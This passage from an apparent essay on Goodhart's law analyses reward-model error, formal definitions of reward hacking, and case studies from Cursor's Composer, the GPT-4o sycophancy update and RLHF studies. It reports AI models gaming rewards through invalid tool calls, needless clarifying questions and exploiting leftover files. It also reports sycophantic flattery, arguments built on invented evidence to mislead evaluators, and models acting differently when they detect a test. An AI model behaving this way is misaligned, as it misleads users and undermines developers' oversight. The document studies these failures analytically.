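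Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the name "cobra effect" for failures in which the regulator creates the incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If the assistant's developers gave free credit to users who kept its edits in their files, some users would ask for pointless edits and keep them.

The developers could limit how much any one account counts, check accounts for coordinated behaviour and keep the scoring rule secret. An extremal failure can happen even if nobody outside the company knows the rule.

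### Heavy-tailed error

In the regressional case, whether a higher measure is still better on average depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.

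The table compares two errors, each with variance 3, added to a goal with a standard normal distribution. One error is normal and the other follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail.

| Measure M | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.10 |

At M = 4 the two are almost the same, so developers could not tell from moderate optimisation which kind of error they have. At M = 40, if the error is heavy-tailed, the output is most likely an ordinary one with a single enormous mistake in its score.

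El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse several such combinations. In one, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value among the selected outputs first rises, then falls sharply, and eventually returns to its level without selection.

M and G become negatively correlated among the outputs with the highest M. If the error's density falls as x^−β, errors above some large x exceed it by x/(β − 2) on average. Suppose β = 3.5 and the threshold is M ≥ 10. Outputs with G = 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass exceed the threshold by about 6.7 on average. Outputs with G = 1 need an error of at least 9, and those that pass exceed the threshold by 6 on average. Among the outputs that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher M.

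As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Normally distributed errors allow much narrower selection at the same correlation.

### Catastrophic Goodhart and KL penalties

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward, may fail to do so when the errors are heavy-tailed. For any reward with such errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. If the goal itself has a light tail, these policies achieve no more of it than the original policy did.

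The construction makes very rare, very highly scored outputs slightly less rare. If a fraction c/t of the policy's outputs have a reward above t, they add at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (c/t) × ln[(c/t)/q], where q is the original probability of a reward above t. For a heavy tail, this divergence approaches zero as t grows. The following table uses c = 10 to compare a heavy tail, q = t⁻³, with a light one, q = e⁻ᵗ.

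| Reward exceeds | Share of outputs | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a penalty of 0.1 points per nat, the policy in the last row gains 10 points of reward and pays 0.00003 for them.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both grow during training, in which case the goal may also improve. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of a light-tailed goal with no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can make the goal's expected value arbitrarily large.

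They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were also consistent with a light tail, though one plot for the larger model was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it cannot rule out heavy tails, but it found nothing like the gains at low divergence in the table.

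If reward models have light tails, the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the goal. In one of their examples, the goal is normally distributed, and the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the goal. Strict selection still picks middling outputs, because only they can have large errors, so the expected goal returns to zero.

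*Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. A bounded reward, such as 1 when a user keeps the assistant's edit and 0 when they remove it, rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But it doesn't help when users keep bad edits, and where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, a bound would hide the gains and losses that matter most.

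Another option is to change the penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence, Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1, which reacts much more strongly than the KL divergence does to outputs that training has made many times more common. For the heavy tail in the table above, its value is about 10,000 in the first row, 100,000 in the second and 100 million in the third, so taking the trick further brings a larger penalty. The paper applies the divergence to the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces over time, and proves that the penalised proxy then gives a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. In the paper's experiments, which included traffic control and RLHF, this penalty often achieved a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the strength chosen.

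### Grading failures by severity

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify failures by what happens to the goal as selection on the measure becomes extreme:

- **No Goodhart:** the measure stays positively correlated with the goal among the selected outputs, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation goes to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
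- **Weak:** the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal approaches its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a negative correlation between M and G among the outputs with the highest M. The later paper's prose treats the two usages as the same, but its formal definition is stricter, so some cases fall into a different class.

| Goal and error | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Formal definitions of Majka and El-Mhamdi |
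|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform goal, independent exponential error | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform goal, independent power-law error | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is larger when the goal is low | Not covered | Strong |

In the third row, the average goal rises and then falls back to where it began. The negative correlation makes this case strong in the earlier sense, but the goal ends at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above its minimum.

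In the last row, high errors occur with low goal values, so selecting for high M selects bad outputs. The expected goal above a threshold m is roughly (η/m)^(b − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, it is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. A lighter tail therefore lowers the expected goal more, the opposite of what the independent cases suggest. When goal and error are both normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the failure stays benign despite dependence, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

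This grading by severity is separate from the classification into four causes. Regressional failure is benign when the error is normally distributed, and weak when the goal is light-tailed and the error is independent and heavy-tailed. The comments that lengthen without limit are an extremal failure, which is strong because their usefulness keeps falling. Rewarding tests produces a causal failure, which is weak as long as half of the edits stay correct. If writing tests used up tokens that the model needed to work out the edit, correctness could fall towards zero, and the same cause would then produce a strong failure. An adversarial failure can have any severity, depending on what the other party wants. The cause indicates which remedy to try, and the severity indicates how much harm further optimisation would do in the meantime.

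There is little research on the connection between causality and Goodhart's law. In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call causality a central question in formalising the law.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong failure is the plausible default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, because the errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. This goes further than the theorems, which establish strong failure only for particular ways in which error and goal can depend on each other. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined don't establish whether strong failure is the default either, since light tails protect the goal only if the dependence between error and goal is also harmless. Maier and colleagues have better support for their claim that developers cannot locate the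 breaking point in advance. In the first table above, for example, the two errors are almost indistinguishable at M = 4.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. They write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for a policy's expected total reward under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

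J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which earns more true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans the same rooms.

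The proviso matters because the proxy becomes hackable once policies can be random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected proxy reward and expected true reward are both 1.2. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen has a lower proxy reward, 1, but a higher true reward, 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same expected reward or both rank all policies identically. Expected reward is a weighted sum, and the policy determines the weights. If two such sums both vary and rank any policies differently, some small change in the weights will raise one and lower the other. Language models are random policies, and training changes their probabilities a little at a time, so a useful proxy for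 them is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the goal does.

For any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, the optimised one and the reference. This guarantee does not extend to other checkpoints, so developers who wanted it for a series of ten would have to prove it for all 45 pairs.

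The definition is also strict in that a pair counts as hackable even if training would never go from one of the two policies to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether hackable proxies are safe under limited optimisation. They suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than specifications to maximise.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive and propose one that starts from a base policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking happens if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

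Whether continual adaptation counts as reward hacking depends on which checkpoint is the base. In the earlier worked example of aligned updates, the gold reward rose from 0 to 1.79 after 45 updates and fell to 0.79 after 100. This is reward hacking if the base is the 45th checkpoint, but not yet if the base is the original model, because 0.79 is still above 0. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, the 45th and 100th checkpoints are enough to make the pair of rewards hackable.

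### Failures that fit several kinds

Suppose a coding assistant whose reward is the number of passed tests learns to edit the tests so that they pass. This acts directly on the metric, as in causal failure. It may also be extremal, because the developers chose the proxy from data in which people rarely altered the tests. It is also a cobra effect if we regard the assistant as an agent responding to an incentive. Skalse and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for cases where an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, though they find the line between this and other reward hacking somewhat imprecise. Under any of these classifications, the developers can prevent the edits by making the test files read-only.

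A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is also hard to classify. An algorithm recommends content over 100 rounds, and each recommendation pulls the user's tastes towards what the user has already seen. The measure of the algorithm's success is based on the correct mechanism but a much weaker pull. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. The failure is extremal because an approximate model broke down at its maximum, and causal because the recommendations changed the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates their objection that tests on fixed data leave out an algorithm's effects on its users.

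People also disagree about whether a model that exploits its own reward is an extremal or an adversarial case. On the extremal reading, training has reinforced outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and the model need not have a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme supports the adversarial reading because it includes a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which a regulator ties an agent's incentives to a metric and the agent's selection then produces a regressional or extremal failure. A trained model fits this description if it counts as an agent. The labels are therefore compatible, since "adversarial" identifies who applies the pressure and "extremal" describes how the relationship between the metric and the goal breaks down.

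*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme defines adversarial failure in terms of agents but the other kinds mostly in terms of statistics. It also finds the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, and doubts that regressional failure is what Goodhart's law was about. By contrast, Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat incentive problems in general as cases of the law.

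How developers classify a Goodhart failure matters when it changes the remedy. If a policy has drifted towards answers that the reward model overrates, it will also give those answers in a new test. Careful judges can mark them down, and developers can refit the reward model on the results. If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, the same test will not reveal the problem. Developers then need to treat the model as they would an adversary, using tests it cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

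### The case against maximising a fixed proxy

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth objects to maximising proxies even when there is no noise and no adversary. The argument uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which limited resources are divided among several valuable features of the world, and the proxy covers only some of those features. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because lowering an omitted feature frees resources for one that the proxy covers, which raises the proxy further.

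In Neth's example, the true value is x + y and the proxy is x. Neither x nor y can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximising the proxy instead gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if x and y both start at 3, but a small rise from 4 if they both start at 2.

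The theorem does not by itself show that maximising a proxy makes things worse, so Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and that every feasible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This is plausible for the coding assistant if the proxy omits security, for example, since few users would want code with no security however well it did everything else. Nobody can write down everything that matters, so developers have to use a proxy, but maximising any fixed proxy of this type eventually does harm.

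The best reply is to optimise for a while, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. Neth discusses this as "chill optimization" and finds it plausible for AI. It is much less demanding than measuring the true value, because developers only need to know whether that value is rising or falling. The theorem covers only the end point of optimisation, not how soon the harm begins, so there may be a long useful period first. Continual adaptation also suits this strategy, since developers can change the proxy each round or return to an earlier checkpoint.

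Neth's main reservation is that even the direction of change may be hard to know. Some effects appear only after a delay, and a decline may have causes other than the optimisation. For example, a security flaw in code the assistant wrote might be discovered months after the update that made such flaws more common. An assistant updated every five hours would have had several hundred more updates by then, and returning to the earlier checkpoint would also discard whatever those updates had improved.

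## What questions, praise and explanations tell a user after training on feedback

Cursor updates its Composer model about every five hours. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described the method, the improvements they measured and two faults that training had introduced. They were reporting on their own company's product and gave no sample sizes or margins of error.

Developers mostly train coding models on simulated programming tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they train Composer on real requests and turn users' reactions into rewards. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens from these interactions, and because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the checkpoint being updated. They say older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

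An A/B test on Composer 1.5 gave two versions of the product to different groups of users and compared how they reacted. With the updated version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so the test is stronger evidence that the proxy rose than that the code got better.

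### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for failing those tasks. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

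Training made broken calls more common even though it never rewarded them. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a policy's probabilities for a request must add up to 1. When training makes failed attempts at a hard task less probable, the model's other possible responses, including broken calls, become more probable. The pipeline had discarded the broken calls, so training never pushed their probability back down.

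Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function.

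Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question scores 0. If a request is clear but difficult, and the model has a 40% chance of writing an edit that the user keeps, editing scores −0.2 on average. Asking a question therefore scores higher, even though the user has nothing to clarify.

### What a clarifying question signals

We can use invented numbers to work out how such a change affects the chance that a request is ambiguous, given that the model asks a question. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous. At first, the model asks a question in response to 80% of the ambiguous requests and 5% of the clear ones. After a series of updates, it still does so for 80% of the ambiguous requests, but now also for 45% of the clear ones.

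| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about ambiguous requests | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Questions about clear requests | 40 of 800 | 360 of 800 |
| Ambiguous, given a question | 80% (160 of 200) | 31% (160 of 520) |
| Ambiguous, given an edit | 5% (40 of 800) | 8% (40 of 480) |

A question like "Should this function also handle empty files?" has the same conventional meaning at both checkpoints. If the early checkpoint asks it, the probability that the request is ambiguous rises from 0.20 to 0.80, so the user has good reason to reread what they wrote. If the later checkpoint asks it, the probability rises only to 0.31. The information in a question, measured as before by KL divergence, drops from about 0.83 nats to 0.03.

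A question may now be evidence that the model finds the request hard. Suppose half of the clear requests are hard for the model, and 340 of the later checkpoint's 360 needless questions are about these. When this checkpoint asks a question, there is then a 65% probability (340 of 520) that the request was clear and the model would have struggled with it. Knowing this could lead a user to check the next edit more carefully or do the work themselves, but a user who takes the question at face value will try to reword the request instead.

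The kept-edit rate would also improve. Say users keep 95% of edits on easy requests and 60% on hard ones, and the early checkpoint's 40 needless questions are split evenly between the two. On clear requests, the early checkpoint makes 380 easy edits and 380 hard ones, and users keep 78% of them. The later checkpoint makes 380 easy edits and only 60 hard ones, and users keep 90%. No single edit has got better, and users end up with 397 kept edits instead of 589. A rise in the share of edits that persist, like the one in Cursor's A/B test, is therefore hard to interpret without the number of edits attempted. (Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this caused its 2.28%.)

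A model can start asking more questions because the model has changed or because its users have. In the example, the model goes from asking a question in response to 20% of requests to doing so for 52%. The early checkpoint would also reach 52% if users became so vague that 63% of their requests were ambiguous, and 96% of its questions would then be responses to ambiguous requests. To tell the two situations apart, somebody has to judge which requests are ambiguous.

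### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Composer's needless questions probably didn't please its users. OpenAI had the opposite problem with an update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users in a trial seemed to like the new version, but it was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI described the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

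OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

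Changes that are harmless on their own could add up to this. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the frank answer scores 0.72 overall and the flattering one 0.58. If they have a weight of 40%, the frank answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight from the primary signal to the ratings would therefore both pass if tested separately, but together they would reward the model for flattery over frankness.

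Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test material, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI launched the model because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

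The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked the answers. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more flattering, the flattery will tend to look like an improvement in a trial scored by the same kind of ratings.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

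### What praise could still tell a user

OpenAI's posts do not report how often either version praised bad work, so these rates are invented. Suppose users show the model 1,000 business plans, of which 300 are sound and 700 are weak. The old version praises 90% of the sound plans and 20% of the weak ones. The new version praises 98% of the sound plans and 85% of the weak ones.

The old version praises 410 plans, of which 270 (66%) are sound. The new version praises 889, of which 294 (33%) are sound, barely above the 30% that a user could have assumed without asking. Criticism remains good evidence, since about 95% of the plans that each version criticises are weak. But the new version criticises only 105 of the 700 weak plans, compared with 560 before, so most people with a weak plan now get praise instead.

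A user who keeps interpreting praise as they did before the model was updated can be badly misled. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for well-being, discusses reports of conversations in which people gradually lost touch with reality. Relatives who read the transcripts said the users came to treat ordinary supportive language as part of their evidence that the assistant was confirming their beliefs. The paper attributes this to rewarding affirmation, which it says teaches a model to confuse emotional support with endorsement.

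OpenAI has since scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

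These are large improvements, and the A/B figures come from random samples of real responses. But the sycophancy score has become a proxy too, and OpenAI does not say whether the graders behind the published results were independent of the ones used in training. A lower score also doesn't guarantee that praise has become informative again. A model that praised 20% of sound plans and 20% of weak ones would flatter few people, but its praise would carry no information about a plan's quality. Praise becomes informative again only if the gap widens between how often the model praises sound plans and how often it praises weak ones.

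Later updates had mixed results on a related problem, how models respond to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, which followed work with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesirable responses to these users by 65–80%. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it reported that the new instant model did slightly worse than the October version on its mental health and emotional reliance evaluations.

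### Sycophancy before feedback

User feedback is probably not the only cause of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at every major training stage of three open model families, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their three benchmarks test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether its personal advice is overly protective of the user's self-image.

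After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after fine-tuning came in the final stage of OLMo 3's training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. In that stage, the model's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

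Praise or agreement may therefore be weak evidence even from a model that no user has rated, and removing user feedback from training would not necessarily make that evidence stronger. But the results do not contradict OpenAI's explanation of its own update, because the open models learned from prepared comparisons of answers, not from users' live ratings.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. It proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. Suppose 30% of all the model's answers are sycophantic. Selecting for reward makes the model more sycophantic if 50% of its high-reward answers are sycophantic, and less so if only 20% are. Preference training could therefore easily have opposite effects on two models, or on one model before and after the reward changes.

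### Explanations and the people who judge them

A user who cannot check an answer may rely on the explanation that comes with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such explanations less reliable. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two separate runs, one with a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other with a reward model fitted to human judgements of arguments on this kind of task. In the second task, a model wrote programs and earned reward when they passed the two easiest tests for each program. Wen and colleagues chose this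 rule because people in their pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. None of the participants knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

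| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators also worked at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

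Training removed some of the signs that had made wrong answers easy to spot. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending choice A and end by defending choice B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and contained invented evidence that readers found more convincing. The original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one case, an evaluator accepted a hard-to-read program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could see that it was wrong.

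A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. It found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, the model could increase its reward only by arguing better.

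Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, a milder case of the missing text.

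*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The first point does little to defend the experiment as a test of good practice, but the second is more interesting because many real users don't have time to check long texts either.

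The human results still stand as measurements. Readers had the whole passage, and they accepted more wrong answers after the training. The critique casts doubt on whether RLHF has this effect when the reward model has the information needed to tell whether an answer is right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They distinguish users from the annotators developers employ to compare answers. Continual adaptation relies heavily on user feedback, and a user who rates an answer without opening the source document has about as much information as the reward model had.

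The chance that an approved answer is wrong is more useful to a reader than the rate at which people approve wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures this chance and calls it false trust. If half of all answers are wrong and people approve 80% of the right ones, false trust rises from 37% to 47% when approval of wrong answers rises from 47% to 70%.

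In the paper's user study, people judged more answers to be correct when they could see the model's reasoning or an explanation. Explanations that argued only for the answer led to the most false trust, and those that gave points for and against led to the least. The study did not test the effects of RLHF, but it suggests a danger in using approval as a reward, because a one-sided explanation can win more approval while telling the reader less about whether the answer is right.

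### Users as a check on reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores feedback. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

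The last point assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt because every failure described here began with a reward that did not. They also say they caught the needless questions through monitoring. Users may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance did not lower the reward enough to stop the behaviour.

Developers can also catch a model exploiting its tasks in simulated training, where there are no users to complain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an exercise in which the model has to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another case, it decompiled a Java library to reconstruct its interface. Cursor caught both cases with automated monitoring tools. Live training has a different advantage. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer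 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and will try tricks there that it does not use in production.

The GPT-4o episode is evidence both for and against relying on users to expose a model's faults. Users in the A/B test before the full release liked the update, and their approval helped it through the review. User feedback helped to expose the fault only after the full release, once the model had reached a very large number of people, and was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

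*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar gap between user satisfaction and the quality of answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with selected truths. Users are unlikely to report these problems in answers they rate highly.

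Users who notice a fault may stop providing feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that some people who felt manipulated by a sycophantic chatbot stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. One user wrote that out of loneliness "you begin accepting it". If people who pull back stop rating conversations and people who accept the sycophancy keep rating them, the remaining ratings will make sycophancy look more popular than it is.

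Cursor's argument is most convincing for faults that users notice soon, dislike and can report. Faults in code often meet these conditions, because bad code tends to fail when somebody runs it, although security flaws are an exception. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. By the next update, someone who asked a chatbot whether to leave their job will not have a finished result to judge, and they may never find out whether the advice was good.

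## How words and reasoning text drift from ordinary language

When the coding assistant asks a needless question, its words still have their usual meaning, but training for reward can also change what words refer to. Language drift occurs when a model's language moves away from ordinary usage, either in form, such as grammar, or in reference, meaning what the words stand for. The clearest examples come from pairs of small models that send each other messages, because researchers can compare each message with what a person would have written.

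### A translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, gave two translation models a joint task. The first model received a French sentence and wrote an English message, and the second translated the message into German. Each had already learned its half of the job from human translations of TED talks, so the messages started out as English. Lee and colleagues then trained the pair together on captions for about 30,000 images. The first model's reward was

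R = log p(correct German caption | message)

where p is the probability that the second model gives to the caption. The second model meanwhile learned to predict the German caption from whatever messages it received. Human-written English captions also existed, but Lee and colleagues kept them out of this training and used them to check what had happened to the English.

They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

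| Training | English messages | German translations |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus a language-model bonus | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus language-model and image bonuses | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When training rewarded only the German output, the German improved but the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. From this, the second model still produced the German word for "man". In another run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that called for "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

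The reward could not prevent this drift, because the German is just as good if the first model writes "punk" for a child and the second learns to translate "punk" as "Kind". Signals are interchangeable in the same way in Lewis's signalling game. Although "punk" lost its conventional meaning, it was good evidence to anyone who knew how the two models used the word that the picture showed a child. Almost the reverse happened with the clarifying questions, which kept their conventional meaning but lost most of their information.

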